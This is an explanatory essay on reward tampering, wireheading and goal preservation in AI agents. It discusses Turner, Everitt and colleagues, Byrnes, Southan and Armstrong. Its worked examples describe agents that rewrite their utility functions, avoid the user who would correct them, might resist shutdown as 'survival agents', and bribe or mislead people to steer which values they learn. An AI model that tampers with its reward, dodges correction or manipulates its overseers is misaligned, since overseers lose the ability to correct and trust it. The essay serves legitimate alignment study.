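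### Trained by reward and wanting reward

These arguments define the reward-seeking agent as one that maximizes reward. The claim that training with rewards will produce such an agent is separate, and Alex Turner disputed it in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. In most reinforcement learning, a reward makes the agent more likely to repeat the computations that led to it. The agent can learn this way without representing the reward or wanting it.

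A robot whose trainers reward it for putting rubbish in a bin may end up caring about rubbish, because training strengthens whatever made it notice rubbish and carry it to the bin. If it later becomes clever enough to discover the button that delivers its reward, training won't have strengthened any tendency to press the button, because it has never done so. It might also foresee that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing and leave the rubbish on the floor. It might then avoid the button for the same reason that the weather AI might refuse to set its counter to the maximum.

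Hibbard gives much the same explanation for not taking up methamphetamine. Using his model of the world, he predicts that addiction would change his motives until he no longer valued his health or his relationship with his wife. Because he values both now, he counts that change as a bad consequence.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the opposite motive. An agent with a *weak wireheading drive* wants a higher reward signal, all else being equal, while one with a *strong wireheading drive* will do whatever it takes to get it. Most people seem to have the weak kind. They will eat a second slice of cake for pleasure, but they would not give up their children for an electrode. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker has the strong kind, so results about it may have little bearing on agents with mixed motives.

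The rats show how an agent can acquire the drive. Olds found that rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in their first hour even when it did nothing, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box. A rat with a well-placed electrode began searching the box eagerly after a single shock, and within a minute or two it was pressing steadily. In a separate maze experiment, rats took over 100 seconds on average to reach the pedal on their first run of the first day, and 12 seconds on their first run of the fourth day. They had not yet received any current that fourth day, so they were running towards something they had learned to want rather than reacting to a stimulus.

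Byrnes applied this to AI in a 2025 post, *Reward Button Alignment*. If programmers connect an agent's reward to a physical button and press it a few times, he expects the agent to want them to press it again, much as a few doses of an addictive drug leave a person wanting more. This is compatible with Turner's argument, because the button was part of the agent's training. Together, the two arguments suggest that an agent's present values protect it only if it can foresee the electrode's effect and hasn't already felt it. The rat couldn't foresee the effect, and by its second press it had already felt it.

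The protection also applies whether the values are good or bad. A miser could refuse to spend a month with generous people for Hibbard's reason, because he foresees that he would come back caring less about money.

### Pain relief and fanaticism

Many changes to one's own inner states are plainly fine, although such changes should generally be suspect if losing contact with the world is what makes wireheading wrong. Pain normally signals damage to the body, but chronic pain can continue long after an injury has healed. A treatment that silences it changes the signal and leaves the tissue as it was, much like rigging a sensor. The difference is that the treatment removes a false signal, while the sensor had been accurate before it was rigged. Someone who numbs a broken ankle to keep running on it is much closer to the weather AI that rigs its barometers.

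An anxious temperament works in a similar way. A man who panics whenever his daughter is ten minutes late does so whether or not she is in danger. If therapy or medication calms him, his fear may come to depend more on whether she is. If it left him feeling nothing when the house was on fire, it would have gone too far. Both outcomes change his feelings without changing anything outside him, so what counts is whether his feelings still vary with his situation.

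This explanation doesn't cover every case. A woman dying of cancer may be in pain that accurately reflects the damage to her body, and have a pump that gives her morphine when she presses a button. She can control the signal about as well as the rat could, yet hardly anyone thinks she should endure the pain for the sake of accuracy. She wants relief for its own sake, since pain is bad even when it is informative. The morphine may also let her talk to her family, which the pain had made impossible, whereas the current kept the hungry rat from its food. To distinguish her from the rat, we have to ask what else each of them was pursuing and how the button or the current affected that pursuit.

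The test also fails in the other direction. Suppose a man joins a sect and comes to judge his whole life by whether he has stopped a conspiracy to poison the reservoirs. There is no conspiracy, but his goal concerns the actual water supply, and he would refuse a machine that merely made him feel he had saved it. A utility function over his model of the world would describe him well. If he treats every clean water sample as proof of a cover-up, his beliefs have lost contact with the world, and we can fault him for that. But another member might have no false beliefs and simply have learned, over months of isolation and sleepless nights, to value the leader's power above everything else. He can check accurately whether the leader is gaining power, and he can fail to achieve his goal, so he is still in contact with the world.

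## The chess program that can rewrite its utility function

The sect member's old friends could still object that he has betrayed what he used to care about. If he had foreseen what months of isolation would do to him, he could have refused to join for the same reason that Hibbard refuses methamphetamine. Any agent that can foresee a change in its criteria can judge the consequences by its current criteria in the same way.

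*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out what this test achieves for ideally rational agents. Its example is a generally intelligent program that plays chess by typing moves such as "Knight F3" into a text interface. After each move, the program receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either player has just won. Its utility function is the latest reward. The designer expects the program to look for good moves, but the program discovers a bug in the interface that lets it replace its utility function by typing a certain command. It can switch to a function that always returns 1, and it then gets the maximum utility for as long as nobody changes the function back.

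An agent that uses the delusion box falsifies some of the input it receives. The chess program still receives the true result of every game and can detect that it is losing, but losing no longer lowers its utility. Everitt and colleagues reserve the term "wireheading" for agents that subvert the evidence or reward coming from their environment, so they don't apply it here. Everitt and Hutter later classified this case as reward function tampering.

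### An action that chooses the next utility function

In the usual model of an agent, an action affects only the world. Here an action $a_t = (\check a_t, u_{t+1})$ consists of a move in the world, $\check a_t$, and the utility function the agent will have at the next step, $u_{t+1}$. The agent can keep its current utility function by choosing $u_{t+1} = u_t$. After each action it receives an observation, and $h_k$ is the record of all moves and observations up to step $k$. A utility function assigns each record a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies this number by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so a constant utility of $x$ per step adds up to $x/(1-\gamma)$.

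The model allows an agent to rewrite itself in any way at any step, which exaggerates what an agent can do. Everitt and colleagues chose this deliberately, because if they can show that an agent with unlimited opportunities to rewrite itself won't misuse them, the result also covers agents with fewer opportunities.

They also study a version in which the action selects the agent's next policy directly. The two versions are similar because, in the ordinary setting, every policy is optimal for some utility function. For any policy, one can write a function that returns 1 if the latest move is the one the policy would have made, and 0 otherwise. A program that plays terrible chess would get a perfect score from the function written for its own policy, without changing any of its moves.

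### Three ways to value a rewrite

Two things determine how an agent evaluates a rewrite. One is whether it scores the future by the utility function it has now or by the one it will have then. The other is whether it takes into account that a rewrite will change how it acts. Let $\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ig}}$ be an expectation that the agent calculates as if its present policy were going to choose all its future actions, and $\mathbb E_{\mathrm{re}}$ one in which each action comes from whatever policy the agent will have by that time. The value of an action $a_t$, given what has happened so far, is then one of the following:

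$$Q^{\mathrm{he}}(a_t) = \mathbb E_{\mathrm{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big] \qquad \text{(hedonistic)}$$

$$Q^{\mathrm{ig}}(a_t) = \mathbb E_{\mathrm{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big] \qquad \text{(ignorant)}$$

$$Q^{\mathrm{re}}(a_t) = \mathbb E_{\mathrm{re}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big] \qquad \text{(realistic)}$$

The hedonistic agent aims for high utility at every future step, as measured by whatever utility function it has at that step. The ignorant agent judges all future steps by its current function but overlooks how a rewrite would change its behaviour. The realistic agent also judges them by its current function, and it correctly predicts how a rewrite would change its behaviour.

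Everitt and colleagues' results about these agents depend on an assumption they call *modification independence*. It requires utility functions to score only what happens in the world, so a rewrite does not in itself raise or lower the agent's utility. The agent must also believe that what it observes depends on its moves and not on changes to its own code. They consider this reasonable if the inside of the agent is fairly secure. A designer could instead prevent dangerous rewrites with a utility function that penalizes all rewrites. But this would also stop an agent from making its code run faster, and a function that permits only the good rewrites may be hard to write.

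The hedonistic agent does best by always choosing the utility function that returns 1, whatever move it makes in the world. Its value is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible. The same result holds for a variant that correctly predicts how the rewrite will change its behaviour, because it still scores that behaviour by the new function.

If policies do not depend on past rewrites, two policies that differ only in a rewrite have exactly the same value for the ignorant agent. An optimal ignorant agent therefore may or may not rewrite itself at any step. Such agents typically come from designs that treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on. An ignorant agent has no reason to rewrite itself, but it can damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that runs into a rock and breaks its own computer.

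The realistic agent is safe in the sense that, if its initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal, and the agent could replace it with one that would make a poor move after some possible observation. Because the agent assigns every observation at least a small probability, this flaw makes the replacement's expected value lower than that of the current policy, so an optimal agent won't switch. The same reasoning applies at each later step. However, a policy the agent does adopt may still contain bad instructions for situations that its own choices will never bring about.

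Hibbard proved a weaker result in 2012, that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of the ignorant agent, which can still ruin itself because nothing makes it choose the harmless policy over others it ranks equally. Their theorem covers every optimal policy of the realistic agent, but it assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will change it and how.

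### The three agents at the chessboard

Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, so that a steady utility of $x$ per step has a discounted total of $10x$. Honest play yields 0.5 per step. If the program installs the function that always returns 1, good and bad moves score the same, so it plays aimlessly and gets 0.05 per step by the old function. The program can make the same move this turn whether or not it rewrites itself, so we count from the next step.

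| Agent | Function that scores the future | Play it expects after the rewrite | Value of keeping the old function | Value of the rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | 5 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | The current one | As good as before | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The current one | Aimless | 5 | 0.5 | Refuses |

The hedonistic program gains more from the rewrite the worse it is doing. If honest play earns $x$ a step, the gain is $(1-x)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 5 in the example but only 0.2 for a program that already earns 0.98 a step. Unlike Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, which isn't sure that it has a box, the chess program knows about the bug, so it has a reason to make the rewrite whenever honest play earns less than 1 a step.

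It isn't clear what the hedonistic program would do afterwards. Everitt and colleagues worry most that it would become a "survival agent" that cares only about continuing to exist so it can enjoy its perfect score, and that people might find it hard to stop. Or it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. Much would depend on how it scored being switched off. It would have reason to resist if shutdown stopped its total score from growing, but not if the new function returned 1 for a world in which it no longer ran.

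The realistic program is less trustworthy than it appears in the table. Suppose it finds another bug, in the chess server, that lets it set the reward to 1 after every move. Its current utility function is just the latest reward, so the same function that made it refuse the rewrite gives this plan a value of 10. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their theorem doesn't rule this out. The test protects whatever function the agent starts with, including a bad one, so the program would reject both bugs only if its function scored the game itself, like that of the chess-playing utility maximizer in the previous section.

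### Playing better chess and giving up chess

In the model, the realistic agent already plays as well as its information allows, so no new utility function could make it play better as judged by its old one. A real program has limited computing power and can't follow every line of play to the end, so it needs a working criterion for judging positions in the middle of the game.

Suppose the program counts the pieces on each side, which earns it the usual 0.5 a step. It calculates that it would earn 0.6 if it also considered its king's safety. Judged by the rewards it is ultimately trying to collect, the change is worth 6 and keeping the old criterion is worth 5, so the change passes the realistic test. The elevator's designers did much the same when they began squaring the waiting times, improving a stand-in for an unchanged purpose.

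For a program with limited foresight, it also matters which criterion judges the next change. If the working criterion does, a later revision could pass because it produces positions with safer kings and more pieces, even if it reduces the program's income from 0.6 to 0.3. An ideal realistic agent would have foreseen this and either refused the first change or made it while keeping the original function as the judge of later ones. A limited program could lose its original purpose over several changes, each of which looked like an improvement when the program made it.

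Suppose the program considers giving up chess for music. It has studied thousands of scores, spent a year comparing the two pursuits, and can find no mistake in its reasons for preferring music. None of this affects the result of the test. If the program would make only aimless chess moves after the change, the change is worth 0.5 by its current function, the same as installing the function that always returns 1, so it would have to refuse both. The switch to music could pass only through a side effect, for instance if studying counterpoint improved the program's chess.

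The realistic test therefore prevents an agent from rigging its utility function, but it does so by blocking every revision of its final ends that would leave it worse off by the old standard. This is a serious drawback if some of those revisions would be improvements. The student who came to care about understanding fails the test if all she wanted at first was a high grade, since she has stopped checking her marks and may well lose a few. If she wanted what a high grade is supposed to certify, she passes easily. If understanding the material happens to raise her grade, she passes in both cases, but if she had wanted only the grade, she passes because her grade rose, which isn't why she changed.

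When modification independence fails, the test can also approve a change of final ends for a poor reason. For example, an engineer might inspect the chess program's code and switch it off unless its goal is to play beautifully instead of to win. If beautiful play scores 0.4 per step under the old utility function, adopting the new goal is worth about 4 and refusing is worth almost nothing. The program would do well to adopt the new goal, but only because of the threat, and a threat to switch it off unless it took up deliberately ugly play would work equally well.

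Everitt and colleagues list other drawbacks of the realistic agent. It will resist designers who try to correct a mistaken utility function. If its function is designed to change as it learns what people value, it will have an incentive to rewrite itself so that it no longer learns, because future changes count as a loss under its current function. It may also remove its own habit of exploring. Some programs occasionally make a random move to discover things they would otherwise miss, and these moves usually lower the expected score by the program's current beliefs. Like the miser who won't spend a month with generous people, the realistic agent avoids changes that might have improved it.

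### Goal preservation and the Gödel machine

Everitt and colleagues tried to make precise an argument that Steve Omohundro published in 2008. Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a "drive" to preserve its goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self is still working towards it, so it has a reason to keep that goal, whatever it is. By "drive" he meant a tendency, not a feeling. *Instrumental succession* recounts that some critics still found the word too human, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated Omohundro's drives as "instrumental values".

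*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Its instrumental convergence thesis adds that some intermediate aims, including keeping one's present goals, help an agent achieve a very wide range of final goals. If both theses are right, we can expect an AI to keep its goals, whatever they are, and shouldn't assume that greater intelligence will lead it to better ones.

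*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* argues that an agent able to alter its utility function will never choose an action that it predicts will do so, because it would then stop maximizing the function it has now. This holds only if the agent is "purely fixated" on that function, which rules out the hedonistic agent, and intelligent enough to make the prediction, which rules out the ignorant one. Everitt and colleagues likewise conclude that Omohundro's drive works only in agents that foresee the effects of a rewrite and judge them by their current utility function. Greater intelligence improves an agent's foresight but doesn't make it judge by its current function, so a more intelligent hedonistic agent would find the rewrite sooner.

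Everitt and colleagues think building an agent around reward, as in reinforcement learning, gives it the hedonistic incentive. If Turner is right that training with reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants it, this worry applies to agents that explicitly plan to maximize reward, and less clearly to every agent trained with reward.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, described in a 2007 paper, is a design for an agent that applies the test by current utility to its own code. It can rewrite any part of that code at any step, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected future utility. A chess program built this way could justify a rewrite by proving that it would find the same moves in half the time, or that considering king safety would win more games. It could not justify installing the utility function that always returns 1, because that change isn't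 beneficial by its current function.

The demand for proof makes the machine more cautious than the realistic test requires. If the chess program had won far more of 10,000 practice games with the new criterion than with the old one, that would be excellent evidence that the change was an improvement, but the machine would still need a proof before it could make the change. A later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, relies on test results instead. Neither proof nor testing would help the program that wanted to take up music, because both would only confirm that music is bad for its chess.

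### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that abandoning a goal is the plain mistake Omohundro's argument suggests it is. They distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis is about means-rationality, and they argue that an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. Before the change it can be doing everything necessary, and after the change means-rationality no longer requires it to pursue the old goal.

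The wide-scope view of instrumental rationality gives them some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) says that a person displays instrumental rationality insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Suppose someone intends to pass an exam, believes that she must study to pass, and doesn't intend to study. On the wide-scope view, rationality requires only that she get rid of this combination. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* says she can do so by deciding to study, by dropping the goal of passing, or by ceasing to believe that she has to study. Critics object that the three aren't equally rational, since giving up the belief seems worse than either of the others. But if dropping the end is at least one permissible way out, instrumental rationality can't forbid it in every case.

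Southan discussed the argument with readers on LessWrong. In one example, a woman called Ronya has the goal on Monday of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal that night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. A commenter proposed counting her failures and argued that on Monday she should keep the goal, because keeping it leads to no failures and abandoning it leads to one. Southan replied that the count is zero either way, because the goal she fails to meet on Tuesday is no longer hers.

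Another critic argued that the mistake comes earlier, when the agent decides to let its goal lapse. Suppose that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She knows this and doesn't press it. According to the critic, she is irrational on the first day, whatever happens on the second, because she still wants a blue wall when she makes that decision and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. Southan, Ward and Semler had anticipated this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will lack the means to your end, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent will never fail at a goal while it still has it.

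The critic's answer seems stronger to me than the exception, at least for goals like Marian's.

If she threw away her only tin of paint on the first day, people would call it a mistake that same day. She wants a blue wall, not merely to avoid failing at goals she still holds.

Suppose instead that Ronya cared only about not failing at goals she had at the time, and that there was a 10% chance she would be too full on Tuesday to eat the cake. Keeping the goal would then bring 0.1 expected failures and dropping it none, so she would have a positive reason to drop it. This reasoning is close to the hedonistic agent's. A commenter suggested that the timing argument restates the theorem about hedonistic agents, but Southan rejected the comparison. He and his co-authors claim only that an agent that abandoned a goal would not be instrumentally irrational. They don't claim that the agent would gain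 anything by doing so, or predict that AIs will do it, and Southan accepts that preserving a goal is usually rational.

Several readers thought the argument applied only to short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips, but the second also changes the agent's goal from making paperclips to making cakes. An agent that looks only one step ahead will be indifferent between them. An agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible over its lifetime will avoid the second, because it would then stop making them. Southan answered that short-sightedness is irrelevant and that the real disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. Seth Herd, whose classification of drift and hacking appeared earlier, had argued in the same discussion that a goal without the force of a desire is hardly a goal. Someone who tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report, but has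 no desire to finish it, is more or less lying.

Another commenter noted that Gandhi cares about avoiding murder in a way that would lead him to resist becoming a murderer, and thought that AIs were likely to care about things in the same way, partly because current ones seem to. Southan found this plausible, but it is a prediction about the AIs that people are likely to build, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion about almost any intelligent agent, however alien. The dispute doesn't affect the theorem about realistic agents, which assumes an agent that judges the whole future by its current utility function. The timing argument challenges the further claim that every rational agent must judge the future this way.

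If the challenge succeeds, the chess program can change its goal from chess to music without being instrumentally irrational. It can also install the function that always returns 1, because it will then no longer have a chess goal to fail at. The realistic test forbids both changes and the timing argument permits both, so neither distinguishes a considered change of goals from reward tampering.

Ends-rationality, or choosing one's ends for reasons, might separate the two cases. Southan, Ward and Semler set it aside because the orthogonality thesis rules out assuming that a superintelligence would have it, but they regard it as obvious that an agent with ends-rationality can also have reason to give up an end. Southan's example is a person whose ultimate goal is to have consistent values and who later decides that consistency doesn't matter in itself. Dropping a goal can also be a mistake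 for a person if her life goes worse without it, though an AI may have no well-being to lose. The program that turned to music could point to something in music that it had come to think worth pursuing, but it could give no such reason for adopting a function that gives every outcome the same score.

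## Rocks and diamonds: an agent that refuses correction

A realistic agent keeps its current criterion even when that criterion is wrong, so it will resist anyone who tries to correct it. The 2021 version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which Everitt and Hutter wrote with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, includes a small puzzle in which an agent does this. The agent moves around a grid one square at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its designers want it to bring diamonds to a goal area and leave the rocks where they are. The *intended reward* at each step, which measures success at the real task, is $d - r$, where $d$ is the number of diamonds in the goal area and $r$ is the number of rocks there.

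The agent receives the *observed reward*, $\theta_d\,d + \theta_r\,r$, where the settings $\theta_d$ and $\theta_r$ are each either 1 or −1. The agent can flip each setting by stepping on that setting's square on the grid. At the start both settings are wrong, so the agent gains a point for every rock and loses one for every diamond. Another square represents the user, who corrects both settings if the agent walks over it.

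The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. The agent starts directly above the user, with a wall to its right, so its shortest route to the diamond and rocks crosses the user's square. Going around the user takes two extra steps.

The designers hope the reward function will end up matching the one they intended, but this depends on what Everitt and Hutter call *intended-RF conditions* (RF means reward function). Here the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk round the user or step on the squares that hold the settings. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail. It can therefore tamper without touching the settings, because if it walks round the user, they stay wrong when they would otherwise have been corrected.

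This grid shows why tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP", as Everitt and Hutter put it. An MDP, or Markov decision process, lists the possible states and actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward in each state. We could describe the whole grid this way by treating the two settings as part of the state. That description would be enough to train an agent, but it would omit that two of the squares hold a reward function and another stands for a person. If the grid were a level in a video game, with levers that change the value of gems, a player who pulled a lever to make rocks valuable would simply have solved the level.

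### Five agents on one grid

Everitt and Hutter work out what five kinds of agent would do here if each behaved optimally by its own lights.

The *standard* agent maximizes observed reward. It gets both settings to 1 and then pushes everything into the goal area. It doesn't need to avoid the user, because it can walk over the user's square, accept the correction, and then step once on the square for rocks to undo the half that lowers its observed reward.

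A second kind of agent, like the Gödel machine, judges its plans by its current reward function. Since that function can change later, the agent may end up undoing its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. How it deals with this depends on whether it anticipates the change.

If it does, it is what the previous section called a realistic agent, and we call it the *protective* agent here. Its starting function assigns 2 points a step to a future with two rocks in the goal area. If the user corrects the agent, it will fetch the diamond instead, which that function scores at −1 a step. Walking round the user delays both rocks by two steps, so the agent loses only 4 points, which it soon recovers in a long episode. It therefore avoids the user, leaves the settings alone and gathers rocks.

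Like the ignorant agent at the chessboard, the *oblivious* agent overlooks how a new function would change its behaviour. It sees no benefit in avoiding the user, so it takes the shorter route across the user's square. On the next step it has the correct function and starts planning to fetch the diamond.

The *direct learning* agent treats the intended reward function as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it. If it knows the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects the diamond.

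The *counterfactual* agent tries to satisfy the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. In this grid, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has explored enough to know how the user changes the settings, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects the diamond.

The table gives the reward per step once each agent has finished moving things. The figures are calculated from the rules and the three stones on the grid, assuming the goal area has room for all three, as a 2×2 area does.

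| Agent | What it puts in the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Diamond and both rocks | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Protective | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Oblivious | Diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Direct learning | Diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | Diamond | 1, or −1 if it never meets the user | 1 |

The protective agent does worst at the real task, worse even than the agent that rewrites its reward function. With $d$ diamonds and $r$ rocks on the grid, the standard agent ends with an intended reward of $d - r$ and the protective agent with $-r$, so the standard agent always does better by $d$. If the counterfactual agent already knows what the user would do, it may go straight to work without a correction, and it will then accept an observed reward of −1 for doing the task properly.

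### Refusing correction

The protective agent looks much better when it starts with the right function. In an earlier blog post, Everitt and colleagues trained agents on a similar grid with rules borrowed from Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words. The reward initially favoured diamonds, but the grid had more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent soon learned to change the reward. It collected more reward than an agent that judged its plans by the current function, but it was much worse at gathering diamonds.

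The second agent in that experiment had learned to estimate separately how many rocks and how many diamonds it could get into the goal area. The current reward setting determined which estimate it maximized. The agent therefore had no reason to change the setting, but it could push the wrong word by accident and would then start collecting rocks.

The code that accompanies the research, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, also includes a grid on which the reward starts out correct. It has three rocks, one diamond and no user. A standard agent can get an observed reward of 4 a step there but an intended reward of −2, while an agent that leaves the settings alone and brings in the diamond gets 1 on both measures. On this grid, the designers want the agent to keep its original criterion.

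The same protective disposition prevents tampering on one grid and is itself tampering on the other. The difference is whether the original function was right, and the agent can't find that out by consulting the function. By its own starting criterion, the agent does everything well. It stays in contact with the world, since it scores only when rocks are in the goal area, and it serves the only ends it has. In the terms used for the weather AI, its refusal is unauthorized but not self-defeating.

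Refusing correction can be self-defeating for people too. Suppose a writer judges her stories by whether her husband likes them, and stops sending them to an editor who would point out that he likes everything. If she wants to write good stories, she is protecting a poor proxy and undermining her own goal. If she only ever wrote to please her husband, she has no reason to care what the editor thinks. She hasn't altered her standard in either case, so a definition of tampering that covers only alterations would miss the first one.

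Agents should not accept every correction. If a second person on the grid, a prankster, set the reward to favour rocks whenever the agent walked past, the oblivious agent would still cross both squares and end up with the values of whoever it met last. Everitt and Hutter think the choice between the protective and oblivious designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

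Designers may also make this choice without noticing. Everitt and Hutter suggest that some variants of the learning algorithm SARSA may naturally produce protective agents, while Q-learning may produce oblivious ones. SARSA evaluates an action partly by what the agent actually does next, whereas Q-learning evaluates it as if the agent will next do whatever looks best.

Even the oblivious agent is safe only if part of the modification independence assumption holds. If other people can read its reward function, for example, it may want to change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. If the function carries information, a protective agent has a further reason to alter it, which is to see how the user reacts.

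### Asking the user and bribing the user

The direct learning agent avoids both the protective agent's stubbornness and the oblivious agent's indifference. It can approach the user and ignore the prankster because it uses the information their interventions provide. For this to work, the agent mustn't be able to choose what it will learn. Everitt and Hutter call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the agent's actions make no difference to the reward function it can expect the process to produce.

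Suppose an agent on the grid gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses, that the user wants rocks and that the user wants diamonds. If it asks, and the user always tells the truth, its belief in "rocks" will go to 1 or to 0. Before it hears the answer, its expected belief is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5,$$

the same as its present belief. The sum works for unreliable users as well. If the user gives the right answer only 90% of the time, the agent's belief will move to 0.9 or 0.1, and the average is still 0.5.

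Now suppose the agent bribes the user to say "rocks", and its learning rule takes the answer at face value. Its expected belief in "rocks" is 1, although it has learned nothing about what the user wants. The bribe is recognizable as tampering because the agent can predict which way it will move its belief.

The agent may have a strong reason to offer the bribe. If it knew that rocks were right, it could earn 2 a step by bringing in both rocks. If it knew that diamonds were right, it could earn only 1. Asking honestly is worth an average of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 a step, but an agent that evaluates the bribe using the beliefs it will have afterwards expects 2. A better designed agent would know that a bribed answer carries no information. After hearing "rocks", it would still give rocks a 0.5 probability of being right. The bribe would then be worth 0, because whatever the agent gathered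 would be as likely to count against it as for it.

The constraint that Everitt and Hutter put on value reinforcement learning ensures that the agent takes only actions that pass a test of this kind. Let $C(u)$ be the agent's present probability that $u$ is the true utility function, $B(r \mid s)$ the probability that it will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(u \mid s, r)$ its belief in $u$ after observing that reward. An action passes if, for every $u$ and every state $s$ the action might lead to,

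$$C(u) = \sum_r B(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s, r).$$

The left side is what the agent believes now, and the right side is the average of what it might believe afterwards.

The design needs this constraint because learning about utility doesn't prevent rigging on its own. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess program assigns a 2/3 chance to losing being worth −1 and a 1/3 chance to losing being worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 on either hypothesis. The program can lose on purpose and set its own reward sensor to read 1. If it treats the reading as genuine, it will infer that losing was always worth 1, so the plan has a value of 1. With the constraint, the expected value of losing is $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$ however the sensor is set, so the program chooses the neutral position.

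They also tried the idea in a toy simulation with 20 states, in which an agent could choose both its situation and what its sensor did to the reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner always picked a state where the sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent recovered the designers' probabilities over ten possible utility functions with high precision, and under most settings its rule allowed only states where the sensor worked properly. The agent acts only once in the simulation, as in the theory, so the results don't show what would happen over a long series of revisions.

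### Cake or death

The constraint comes from a principle that Armstrong (2015) called "conservation of expected ethics" in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. *Motivated value selection* occurs when an agent's current values influence which values it learns later. An agent that learns by asking people questions could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, phrase its questions misleadingly, or threaten them. It could also frame a moral dilemma in whichever way tends to get the answer its current values favor.

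Armstrong's illustration comes from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent is split 50–50 between thinking it ought to bake cakes and thinking it ought to cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right.

If the agent judges its future actions by its present values, it won't ask. Without asking, it will cause three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to it now. If it asks, it will either bake a cake, worth 0.5 by its present values, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. The agent errs by using its old, divided values to score a choice it will make with better information. If it scores each future by what it will have learned by then, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

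This correction doesn't help if the agent has already worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking would then certainly lead to one cake, worth 1. If the agent's values stay at 50–50 until somebody tells it the answer, not asking is still worth 1.5. So the agent doesn't ask, which Armstrong compares to the human idea of plausible deniability. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, the agent would have given up some utility to get the answer.

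Conservation of expected ethics deals with this by requiring that no action change the agent's expected belief in any set of values. An agent that knows it would hear "cake" must therefore already believe that cake is the right value. This requirement resembles Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which someone who knows what she will come to believe should believe it now.

Armstrong then found a loophole in his own principle. Suppose the agent can make three of one option, cake or death, but only one of the other, and it will learn which is easier before it acts. If it doesn't ask which option is right, it will make three of the easy one, for an expected value of 1.5. If it asks, it expects a reliable source to say that the hard option is right, so it will make only one, worth 1. It therefore prefers not to ask. Because cake and death are equally likely to be the hard option, asking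 leaves the expected belief in each at 0.5, which satisfies the principle even though the agent is avoiding information about its values.

To close this gap, Armstrong requires the equation to hold given any fact. Given that cake is the easy option, asking would lower the agent's belief in cake from 0.5 to 0, so the stronger rule requires the agent to have made that change already. He says he doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies this rule in general, and that it may be too strict to be useful.

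His alternative is to compensate the agent for changing. When the agent switches from utility function $u$ to utility function $v$, its new score is

$$v - E(v \mid \text{switch}) + E(u \mid \text{no switch}).$$

Suppose the agent on the grid expects 20 points from rocks if its reward function stays the same, and 10 from diamonds if the user corrects it. After the correction, it expects 10 − 10 + 20 = 20, so it gains nothing by seeking or avoiding the user. It gathers only rocks until the correction and only diamonds afterwards.

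This makes it behave much like the oblivious agent, with the same lack of foresight. It might smash the diamond to reach a rock one step sooner, though it knows it will want the diamond in a moment. Armstrong acknowledges that the agent will give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. He also wants it to be indifferent only to changes its programmers have told it to accept, and to resist illegitimate ones. The design therefore depends on someone deciding beforehand which changes are legitimate.

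### Ways to pass the test and still be wrong

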